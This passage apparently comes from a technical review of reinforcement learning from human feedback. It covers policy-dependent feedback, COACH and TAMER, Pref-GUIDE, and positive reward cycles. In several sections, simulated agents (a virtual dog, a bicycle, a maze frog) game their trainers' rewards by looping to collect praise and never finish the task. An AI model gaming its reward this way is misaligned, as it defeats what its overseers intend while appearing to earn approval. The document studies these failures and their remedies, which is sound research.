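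The fixed-size adjustments that allow this flexibility may also limit performance. Knox and Stone suspected that these adjustments had held back their Tetris agents. Deep TAMER probably adapts more slowly to a new standard because it keeps learning from stored key presses that the trainer may no longer agree with.

### The same step after different behaviour

For a long time, the main evidence that trainers change their standards was that they gave less feedback as training went on. Cobot's users did this, as did the trainers in the garden-path study described in the next section. In the Tetris experiment, the total feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, even though the games stayed about the same length. But tired trainers would also give less feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would reward an action in one case and punish it in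 another, which tiredness couldn't easily explain.

The researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three.

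After every step, the participant moved a slider to give feedback, from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers recorded this as a number from −50 to 50, with zero for "Do Nothing". The dog walked to the goal three times, and its behaviour followed a script that ignored the feedback. On the first two walks it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk it was always alright. These are the responses to the first step of that walk:

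| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog improved) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (so the dog got worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise, even though every group saw the same step from the same cell. If feedback depended only on the action, the rows should have been about equal. Feedback for the improving dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two dogs, which did not differ significantly from each other.

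MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback *policy-dependent* if it varies with how well the learner has been behaving. Their experiment is good evidence that people give such feedback, and tiredness can't explain the result because all the participants had watched the same number of walks. Responses varied, though. In the improving group the mean was well below the median, so some participants must have punished the step even though it was an improvement.

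The experiment shows that people with different expectations judge the same step differently. A trainer whose expectations rise as her agent improves would presumably also come to judge the same step differently, but the experiment doesn't show this because each person trained only one dog.

### Feedback as a comparison

How should an agent learn from feedback like this? MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. The formal name for this comparison is the *advantage* of an action:

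$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy. Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a once and then follows π, and V is the expected return if it follows π from the start. V is therefore the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the advantage of each action for agents with different habits:

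| The agent almost always takes | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action (V = 1) | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The middle action (V = 2) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The best action (V = 3) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The trainer gives the middle action +1 when the agent usually does worse and −1 when the agent usually does better, although the action's value is always 2. A trainer who gives feedback this way automatically raises the standard as the agent improves, without planning any stages.

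The trainer's praise also fades as the agent improves. If the agent takes the middle action with probability *p* and the worst action the rest of the time, V is 1 + *p*, so the advantage of the middle action is 1 − *p*. Her reward for the middle action is almost 1 at first, 0.5 when the agent takes it half the time, and 0.1 when the agent takes it nine times out of ten. Once an agent always takes the best action, that action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage. This could explain why Cobot's average reward fell even for the users whose preferences it had learned best.

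MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers are taught to fade their praise, give larger rewards for larger improvements, and raise the criterion for reward. Fading praise saves the trainer work, and she doesn't have to announce when training is over. The larger rewards show the learner which changes matter most. MacGlashan and colleagues call raising the criterion "policy shaping", which is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method of the same name.

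### How COACH changes the policy

Unlike TAMER, COACH has no reward model and changes the policy directly. For each situation, the agent keeps a set of numbers, θ, that determine how likely it is to choose each action. After feedback *f*, the program updates them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. The program divides by π(s, a), the probability of the action, because the agent receives more feedback on actions it takes more often.

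For example, suppose an agent has three actions, each with a preference score of zero. The softmax, a standard formula that turns higher scores into higher probabilities, gives each action a probability of 1/3. With α = 0.3, one reward of +1 for the middle action raises its score to 0.2 and lowers the other two to −0.1, so the probability of the middle action rises from 33% to 40%.

If the trainer then stops responding, *f* is zero, so the adjustment is zero and the probability stays at 40%. The trainer can therefore phase out praise without erasing the behaviour it taught. In a Q-learning agent that treats silence as a reward of zero, the value of the action would fall instead.

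MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

where v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. Feedback equal to the advantage meets this condition, with v(s) = V(s). But a trainer who is too harsh or too generous also meets it, as long as she is equally harsh about every action in the same situation.

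The example with three equally likely actions shows why. Suppose the trainer takes one point off all her feedback. The missing point lowers the middle action's score by 0.2 each time the agent takes that action, and raises it by 0.1 each time the agent takes one of the others. If the agent takes each action once, the changes cancel out. In practice, they would make learning less steady, because the agent doesn't take its actions in such a regular order.

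The condition is still hard for a trainer to meet. To judge an action's advantage, she has to know how the agent usually behaves, which she can only estimate by watching it, and predict what it will do next. Suppose Sophie picks up the flour but almost never goes on to bake the cake. If only the finished cake has value, the advantage of picking up the flour is close to zero. A trainer who was shaping Sophie would still praise the action, because it is the first step of the task. Her feedback fits the formula only if she places some value on partial progress.

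### A test with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid of eight by five cells. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the edge. Arriving earned +5, and each of the six cells directly between the two corners cost 1 point, so the best route went around them. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
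|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly at first, but learned when feedback could reach earlier moves |
| Extra +1 for every correct move | Failed | Did best | Did almost as well |
| Advantage | Mostly failed | Did badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The bottom row shows how much worse an algorithm can do when its designer makes the wrong assumption about the trainer, but COACH's success there doesn't mean it is better at learning from people, whose feedback may not match the advantage.

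The comparison is also slightly unfair to TAMER. The version in this test added each reward to a running total for the action, so early praise kept the total positive until later punishment outweighed it. Old praise loses influence faster in Knox and Stone's version, which might have helped when feedback on an action changed from positive to negative.

### The robot that unlearned

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. She taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Teaching each one took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

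The robot acts so quickly that a reward has to affect more than one action. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, and applies each reward to everything in it. The record used for rewards of +1 and −1 faded by half about every 0.45 seconds. The one used for +4 took almost four minutes to fade by half, so a +4 could reinforce practically everything the robot had done since training began.

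The trainer used the larger reward in *luring*, a technique from animal training. She first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. When it arrived, she sent a reward of +4, which reinforced turning toward the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

In another behaviour, the robot had to travel back and forth between the two objects. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When she put both objects in view, the robot moved from one to the other and back.

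With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not these two. It tended to forget old behaviours as it learned new ones. After training with the cylinder, for instance, it drifted off course when it was time to go back to the ball.

MacGlashan and colleagues then set up a situation in which TAMER unlearned an action because the trainer had rewarded it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball and to move forward if it could see only the cylinder. To teach it to stay still, the trainer gave many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large number. She then taught it to move toward the cylinder. When she showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after she rewarded it once, it moved forward.

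Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving forward. The trainer sends +1 for staying. With α = 0.3, the prediction for staying changes to

$$3 + 0.3 \times (1 - 3) = 2.4$$

which is lower than the prediction for moving forward. To the trainer this is praise, but TAMER treats it as evidence that staying is worth less than it had predicted. In COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

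MacGlashan and colleagues blame this on TAMER not treating a reward of zero as special. That explanation doesn't quite fit Knox and Stone's 2008 version, which ignores a reward of zero. The danger is praise that gets weaker, as it does when a trainer tapers her rewards. Someone training a TAMER agent would do better to give full praise or none.

Weaker praise can also mean that the agent has done something less well, so which algorithm responds correctly depends on what the trainer means. If she usually gives +4 and now gives +1 because she is disappointed, TAMER lowers its rating of the action, as she intended, while COACH makes the action more likely.

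The robot results are also hard to generalise. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built to handle. A trainer unfamiliar with the concept of advantage might have needed far longer than two minutes.

### Do people's rewards match the advantage?

The virtual dog provides a rough test of the assumption behind COACH. A step that is exactly what the dog usually does should have an advantage of zero, but participants gave the dog that was always alright average feedback of −18.3. The dog that got worse should have received the lowest feedback, but it averaged −10.8.

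People may also have compared the dog with the target behaviour and taken off points for any detour, since they knew a faster route existed. But this doesn't fully explain the results either. Suppose each person's feedback is a fixed penalty for the detour plus a score for how much the dog has changed. The feedback for the unchanged dog implies a penalty of about −18, and the feedback for the improving dog implies a score of about +28 for improvement. If getting worse lowered the feedback as much as improving raised it, the dog that had been good should have received about −46.

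People may be more forgiving toward a learner that has done well before. Or they may have been annoyed with the unchanged dog, which had taken the same detour on two earlier walks and ignored all their feedback. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

COACH may still work despite this mismatch. Its convergence condition allows a trainer to be harsher overall, as long as her feedback reflects the differences between the actions available at the time. Testing that would require comparing feedback on several actions by the same kind of dog, but the researchers reported feedback on only one action.

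Later researchers have nevertheless built on the stronger assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH and treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage, meaning it is correct on average. The virtual dog experiment supports only the weaker claim that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) repeats the weaker claim and adds that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from feedback.

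Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, took a different approach. Since nobody knows in advance how a trainer will give feedback, they wanted one algorithm that would cope with several possibilities:

- *Reward feedback* is the task's own reward for the latest action.
- *Policy feedback* is 1 if the action matches the behaviour the trainer has in mind and 0 if it doesn't.
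- *Advantage feedback* compares the action with the agent's recent behaviour.

Researchers found that the original COACH can settle on worse behaviour than necessary because it ignores the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point now or 2 points ten moves later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the agent should take the 1 point. An agent that behaves as if γ were 1 will wait for the 2 points.

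Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each change to the policy by γ^t, where *t* is the number of moves since the attempt began. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum. But with γ = 0.9, feedback on the fiftieth move counts for about half a percent as much as feedback on the first, so a trainer would have little influence late in a long attempt.

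The proof also assumes that the trainer sticks to one kind of feedback and applies it perfectly. Under this assumption, a trainer using policy feedback can't change her target behaviour. The proof therefore doesn't cover a trainer who at first gives feedback of 1 for any step toward the goal, and later only for steps on the shortest route. Of the three kinds, only advantage feedback changes as the agent improves.

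### Comparing moments close together

If a trainer's standards rise slowly, her judgements over a few seconds should still be consistent. Ji and Chen (2025) used this idea in *Pref-GUIDE* to improve the network that takes over from the trainer in GUIDE. They reused the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers, so they needed no new feedback.

Suppose that early in the treasure game, an evaluator gives about +0.6 when the agent heads for the treasure and +0.2 when it wanders. Later she is stricter and gives +0.1 for heading for the treasure and −0.3 for wandering. A network that learns to predict these scores is trained on a higher score for early wandering than for late progress, even though at any one time she prefers progress.

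*Pref-GUIDE* therefore replaces the scores with comparisons. The program takes ten consecutive scored clips of the agent's behaviour, which cover about five seconds, and compares every pair, making 45 comparisons. For each pair, it records which clip had the higher score, or a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. It then moves on by one clip and repeats the process.

A reward model learns from these comparisons. If it assigns rewards *r* to clips A and B, the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

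$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

A difference of 1 between the rewards corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the evaluator's general strictness cancels out, much as v(s) does in COACH.

Ji and Chen also combined the evaluators' judgements. They trained a separate reward model for each evaluator and had all 50 models vote on every pair of clips. If 35 models voted for clip A and 15 for clip B, the label for A would be 0.7. They then trained a final reward model on these labels.

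The agents first trained with live human feedback, for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in the other games. They then continued with one of the reward models, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the others. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 evaluators and separately for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, who tend to train better agents.

| Game | Comparisons from one evaluator | Votes from all the models |
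|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 | Better than GUIDE |
| Finding treasure | Better than GUIDE with the top 15, slightly worse with all 50 | Better than GUIDE and than a reward designed by experts |
| Hide and seek | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 | Better than GUIDE and than a reward designed by experts |

Voting has a large advantage over GUIDE that has nothing to do with changing standards. A GUIDE agent learns from one person's ten minutes of feedback, while the voting model learns from fifty people's, more than eight hours in total. A fairer comparison is between voting and a single reward model trained on everyone's data. Voting did better than the single model in the treasure and hide-and-seek games, but worse in bowling.

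### Rising standards or noise?

Ji and Chen believe that evaluators reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal. To look for evidence, they used an image-processing network to describe each clip, then plotted the clips with similar ones close together and coloured each point by its feedback. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, clips that looked alike had often received very different feedback. The pattern was weaker in bowling.

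Ji and Chen take this as support for their hypothesis, but the plot can't show that standards rose. Its colours represent feedback, not time, so an evaluator who got steadily stricter could produce the same plot as one who moved the mouse at random.

Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart and found that the feedback differed widely. This is better evidence because it takes time into account. But if standards were rising, the later clip should usually have the lower score, and they show only that the scores were different.

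An evaluator with a fixed standard could also give different scores to clips that look nearly the same. In the treasure game, she might reward the agent for looking into a corner for the first time and punish it for going back a minute later, because the second visit wastes time.

Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit and compared clips from the whole session. That supports their assumption that feedback is more consistent over short periods, but the reason is unclear. The evaluator's standards may have risen, or her attention may have drifted. She may also have moved her hand slowly, which would give clips a second apart similar scores whatever the agent was doing.

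A more direct test would show evaluators the same recording twice, once near the beginning of training and again near the end. If their standards rise with the agent's ability, they should score the recording lower the second time, and the drop should be smaller for people whose agent hasn't improved. If their feedback is just noisy, the second score should be higher about as often as it is lower.

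Noise seems to have been a serious problem in the treasure game. With all 50 evaluators, short-range comparisons alone did slightly worse than GUIDE, even though they should have removed most of the effect of a slowly rising standard. Performance improved once the models voted, which mainly cancels errors that differ from person to person.

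## How can a teacher's rewards teach the wrong behaviour?

Even a consistent, fully attentive trainer can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. If she praises every correct step, an agent that adds up future rewards may earn more by repeating some of those steps than by finishing the task. This can happen when the steps are part of a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

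### A dog on a garden path

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with Fido, a dog who has to reach the house without trampling the flowers. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles, with Fido in the bottom left corner and the house in the top right. The correct route is up, up, right, right, along a path that borders the four garden tiles.

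Suppose his owner praises him (+0.5) for each step along the path toward the house and for each step out of the garden. She scolds him (−0.5) for stepping into the garden, moving around inside it, or walking backwards along the path. When Fido reaches the tile beside the house, he can turn down through the garden and go back to the start:

| Step | Up | Up | Right | Down | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
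| Reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Four praises and two scoldings add up to +1 per lap. Entering the house ends the day and stops the rewards, so a dog that wants as much reward as possible, and doesn't mind waiting for it, will circle forever. A deadline doesn't solve the problem, because if each day lasts ten steps, Fido can still walk one lap and use the last four steps to reach the house.

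He can also take a shorter lap by stepping left from the first garden tile back onto the path, then going up and right. That lap has one scolding and three praises, so it earns +1 in four steps instead of six.

Whether circling pays depends on the discount factor, γ, and on R, the reward for entering the house. Suppose Fido is on the tile beside the house. He can go in and receive R, or he can walk the long lap and face the same choice six steps later. From this tile, the lap is worth

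$$C = 0.5\,(-1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^5)$$

Going in now is better if R is greater than C + γ⁶R, which means

$$R > \frac{C}{1-\gamma^6}$$

The same calculation for the short lap gives the last column of this table:

| γ | R needed to beat the long lap | R needed to beat the short lap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any positive reward | Any positive reward |
| 0.7 | Any positive reward | 0.35 |
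| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | No reward is enough | No reward is enough |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the later praise is discounted too heavily to make up for the scolding that comes first. At γ = 0.99, the owner would have to make the reward for entering the house about fifty times as large as an ordinary "good dog". A large final reward can therefore break the cycle whenever γ is below 1, but the owner would need to know how much Fido discounts and which laps he can take.

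### The bicycle and the missing penalty

Programmers can make the same mistake when they write a reward in advance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for heading toward the goal but didn't punish it for heading away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point, because it gained reward on the half of each circle that headed toward the goal and lost none on the other half.

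A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write an extra reward that can't have this effect. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem more promising. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Laud's opportunity value is an example, with the true value of each state as its potential.

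To see why loops don't pay, add up the extra reward over *n* moves. Each potential along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If γ = 1 and the agent ends where it began, the two remaining terms cancel and the lap earns nothing. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps moving, leaving −Φ(s₀). An agent that finishes the task gets the same total if the designer sets the potential of the finish to zero. Every way of behaving from a given state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best way to behave doesn't change.

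Fido's owner came close to this without knowing it. With γ = 1, her rewards match the changes in potential for every step of both laps except one if the path tiles have potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the garden tile in the centre has 0, and the tile below it has −0.5. The exception is Fido's step from the tile beside the house to the garden. His potential falls from 1.5 to 0, so the reward should be −1.5. She gave him −0.5, so he gains one point on each lap.

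A person giving live feedback is unlikely to scold Fido enough to cancel all the praise collected on the way up the path, because scolding usually reflects how bad a single step looks. She may also reward the same step differently on different laps. And since people tend to give more praise than punishment, as they did in Sophie's Kitchen, the total for a loop is more likely to be positive.

A trainer who supplies all of the reward also needs more than potentials. If all her rewards were changes in potential, every route would have the same return, and a far-sighted agent would have no reason to enter the house. She would need to add a separate reward for entering it.

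### Do people create these cycles?

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people on Mechanical Turk to help train a school of 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible move in the yard. After each step, the participant set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding halfway to the shock and praise halfway to the treats. The researchers told participants that equal distances from the middle were equally good or bad.

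Of the 39 people, 36 gave a net positive reward for the six steps of the long lap. The average net reward was +1.20, slightly more than in the example above. About nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. They therefore expected dogs to accept punishment for the sake of later praise, and a dog that does so will find the lap worthwhile.

Two large groups of 17 people each emerged from the data. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*, and it creates an even easier cycle, because a dog can collect reward by pacing between two path tiles. Most people in this second group had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand. They may have wanted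 to teach the dogs to stay on the path before teaching them where it led. If so, they were shaping the dogs, and the cycle came from rewarding the first approximation.

Because judging isolated steps by different dogs is an unusual way to train, a second experiment gave 37 people a single dog for eight days. The dog followed a script, improving over the first five days and taking the perfect route on the sixth and seventh. On the eighth day it walked the long lap. This time 24 of the 37 gave the lap a net positive reward, and the average fell to +0.67.

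Rewards for correct steps declined from the third day but never reached zero, so some people seem to have been weaning the dog off praise. This can accidentally remove a cycle. If scolding stays at −0.5, the long lap no longer earns a net reward once praise falls below +0.25.

### Reward as communication

Ho and colleagues argue that people reward a dog for walking in circles because they use reward to comment on each step, not as something the dog will try to collect. Praise means the step was right, and scolding means it was wrong. A dog that understood this would gain nothing from a second lap, because it would hear the same comments again.

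*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a toddler struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles, encourages her and then leaves the room, but the child keeps trying. If she had been working for the smiles, she would be expected to stop when they did. Instead, she treats the encouragement as information that she is on the way to opening the box.

The original slider mixed physical rewards and punishments with verbal ones, a possible flaw because people might use words to communicate but biscuits to reinforce. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested the two kinds separately. They gave 40 people a scale from a shock to a biscuit and another 40 a scale from a harsh scolding to strong praise. With the physical scale, 36 people created a cycle, and with the verbal scale, 35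 did.

The most informative experiments replaced the scripted dog with real learning algorithms. Four maximised future reward, and two, like Advise, treated feedback as evidence about which action is right. This second kind keeps a probability for each policy the teacher might have in mind, which in one version meant all 2,592 ways of choosing one move for each tile. After each piece of feedback, it raises the probabilities of the policies that agree with the feedback and lowers the rest.

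The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that each algorithm could learn the route. One simulated teacher rewarded the agent only for entering the house and punished it for stepping into the garden or moving backwards. All six algorithms learned from this teacher, including the two that treat feedback as commentary.

180 people each trained one dog for ten days. They taught every kind of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as comments on their actions learned to complete the route reliably. The reward-maximising dogs often collected praise on the path without going inside. Their teachers could have cut the rewards for the early steps, but they gave about as much as the teachers whose dogs were learning well.

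Another 180 people trained dogs that never made random moves, and a further 180 trained a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet. Both experiments showed the same pattern. In the first of the three experiments, dogs that could plan ahead using a map of the yard were harder to teach than reward-maximising dogs that learned by trial and error, because a better planner is better at finding the loop that yields a net reward.

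### Objections to the communication account

These results show that people's rewards often contain cycles, but it's harder to show what people meant by those rewards. A teacher could intend her praise as an incentive and not notice that it adds up around a loop. Ho and colleagues remark that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went in circles even though they certainly meant their reward as an incentive.

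The experiments with learning dogs partly answer this objection, because people watched the dogs fail and didn't change their rewards. But the teachers had only ten short days, and a dog pacing on the path might look confused rather than greedy. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell some teachers that the dog wants as many treats as possible. If those teachers still created cycles, they would probably be making a planning mistake. If the cycles disappeared, that would suggest that teachers who aren't told this are using rewards to communicate.

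The reward for the cycle also fell when training lasted longer. In another of the 2019 experiments, 41 people trained a scripted dog that took the perfect route for seven straight days before walking the long lap. The average reward for the lap was only +0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero. Ho and colleagues reply that people were still rewarding the early steps, that other loops may still have earned a positive total reward, and that someone who saw reward as an incentive could easily have made the lap's total clearly negative. Even so, the result shows that people may not keep rewarding a cycle indefinitely if the learner does well.

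Teachers can combine the two uses of reward. A dog can learn from a biscuit that it did the right thing partly because dogs like biscuits. If rewards were arbitrary signals, a teacher could just as easily use shocks to mean "right", and nobody would expect that to work. Ho and colleagues accept this point and expect people to mix the two strategies in many situations.

Real dogs and children are also puzzling, because people manage to train them even though they are good at pursuing rewards. Ho and colleagues think they may understand feedback as communication. But a real dog gets tired, may want to go indoors, and may care little about praise six steps away, any of which could stop it from circling. The virtual dogs had no wishes of their own, and every experiment used the same nine tiles, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

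### What happens when the agent looks further ahead?

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that every earlier project with human reward had discounted the future unusually heavily. Programmers who write a reward by hand rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75 and TAMER uses 0. One project set γ to 0.99, but its agent chose an action every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone suspected that heavy discounting worked because of positive circuits, which are cycles of behaviour that earn net positive reward.

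Knox and Stone first reused reward models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. A new agent learned from each model for 4,000 attempts at various values of γ. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each was repeating a loop. The agents often performed well at first and then got worse as they learned to collect more reward.

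This comparison could be unfair to far-sighted agents, because the people had trained agents that maximised only the next reward and might have given different feedback to other agents. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent with the same γ used in the later evaluation.

The agent, a robot frog called Kermitbot, had to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. The program, VI-TAMER, learned a reward model as TAMER does, but it also used a map of the maze to plan ahead. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times between moves, so its plan was close to the best possible for the rewards the trainer had given. If the frog failed to reach the water, the program was probably pursuing the wrong goal rather than planning poorly.

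After exclusions, 42 people trained a frog with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but frogs reached the water five times in significantly fewer sessions with γ = 0.9 than with γ = 0, and frogs with γ = 1 did worst.

The maze had so few cells that Knox and Stone could check each reward model for cycles exactly. They found at least one cycle in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%, though a preview earlier in their paper gives 86.6%. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created a cycle.

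In each group, the frogs that never reached the water had the trainers who gave the highest ratios of reward to punishment. Trainers normally give more reward to an agent that is doing well, so this result would be hard to understand without the idea of a positive reward cycle.

The trainers did adapt to some extent. Everyone with a myopic frog gave more reward than punishment, but most people whose frog had γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the frog hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The trainers' adaptation fits poorly with the 2019 finding that teachers kept rewarding dogs that exploited them. The frog's trainers may have found it easier to change because they could press a key at any time and had already practised. But some of the difference may come from the agents, because a frog that circles keeps producing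 behaviour for its trainer to punish.

### Making the goal a new beginning

In a game that ends at the goal, an agent that reaches the goal gives up all later reward. Knox and Stone removed this drawback by making the task *continuing*, without changing the maze or the frog that the trainer saw. When the frog reached the water, the program treated the arrival as a move back to the start, so the agent could expect more reward afterwards.

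The change matters most for trainers who are generous about everything. Suppose a trainer adds 0.5 to every reward she gives and γ = 0.99. In a continuing task, every policy gains

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} = 50$$

so her generosity doesn't affect which policy is best. In a task that ends at the goal, circling forever still gains 50, but a frog that takes the 19-move route gains only about 8.7. The same generosity now favours circling.

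Fido's owner could use this method too. If Fido returns to the start each time he enters the house, and she gives him +1 for entering, the correct route earns 2.5 points in four steps, or 0.625 per step. The long lap earns about 0.17 per step and the short lap 0.25. Pacing earns only 0.5 per step, even if the owner praises every step on the path. If γ is close to 1, Fido chooses the behaviour with the highest average reward per step, so he goes to the house. He would still circle if some loop had a higher average than the correct route.

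Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 people and a continuing task. Success was now similar for every γ below 1 and highest at 0.99, where 19 of the 23 frogs reached the water five times. It was unsurprisingly lower at γ = 1, because without discounting, every loop with a positive average reward earns an infinite total, and the agent can't compare these totals.

Even if a myopic frog does about as well as one that looks ahead, it may learn only which move to make in each cell, and not that those moves lead to the water. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained frogs from each of ten cells off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. They then blocked the route two cells from the end. Nine of the 19 frogs found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at the lower values. Frogs with different values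 of γ may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could account for some of the difference in the first test.

### Where it didn't help

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every cell because the maze is tiny. In a larger task, an agent usually has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested this with another program that planned by simulating sequences of up to 40 moves from the frog's current position.

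This program did much worse, even in the continuing task. The median frog needed 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone think that generous trainers were again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of zero, and mostly positive rewards raise the values of the cells near the frog. Distant cells that the program hasn't evaluated stay at zero, so the frog tends to stay where it is. While it stays there, the trainer can't reward the moves near the water.

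Starting every cell at a higher value would encourage the frog to explore. But it might then spend a long time on moves the trainer had already punished, and she could reasonably conclude that it wasn't learning. Knox and Stone suggest starting at a modest estimate of the average reward, but they left this for later work.

With this program, making the task continuing did not clearly increase the number of arrivals. Fewer frogs seemed to relapse after finding the shortest route (four of 11, compared with seven of nine when the task ended at the water), but the groups were too small to be sure. On Mountain Car, an agent with a similar limitation did better in the continuing version than in the original for every γ from 0.3 upward, though it still performed badly when γ was above 0.9.

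A final experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the attempt or, in the continuing version, sent the frog back to the start. When a task ends at the goal, a trainer can normally punish every action so that the agent finishes as soon as it can. The pit makes this strategy fail, because an agent trained only to end the punishment quickly will jump in.

The best results again came from VI-TAMER in the continuing task. But when the task ended at the water or the pit, more frogs reached the water ten times with the weaker program than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect the weaker program was less likely to find the positive reward cycles. The dogs that planned with a map of the yard had the same disadvantage as VI-TAMER. If the rewards favour the wrong behaviour, making an agent better at maximising them can make the result worse.

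### Choosing a remedy

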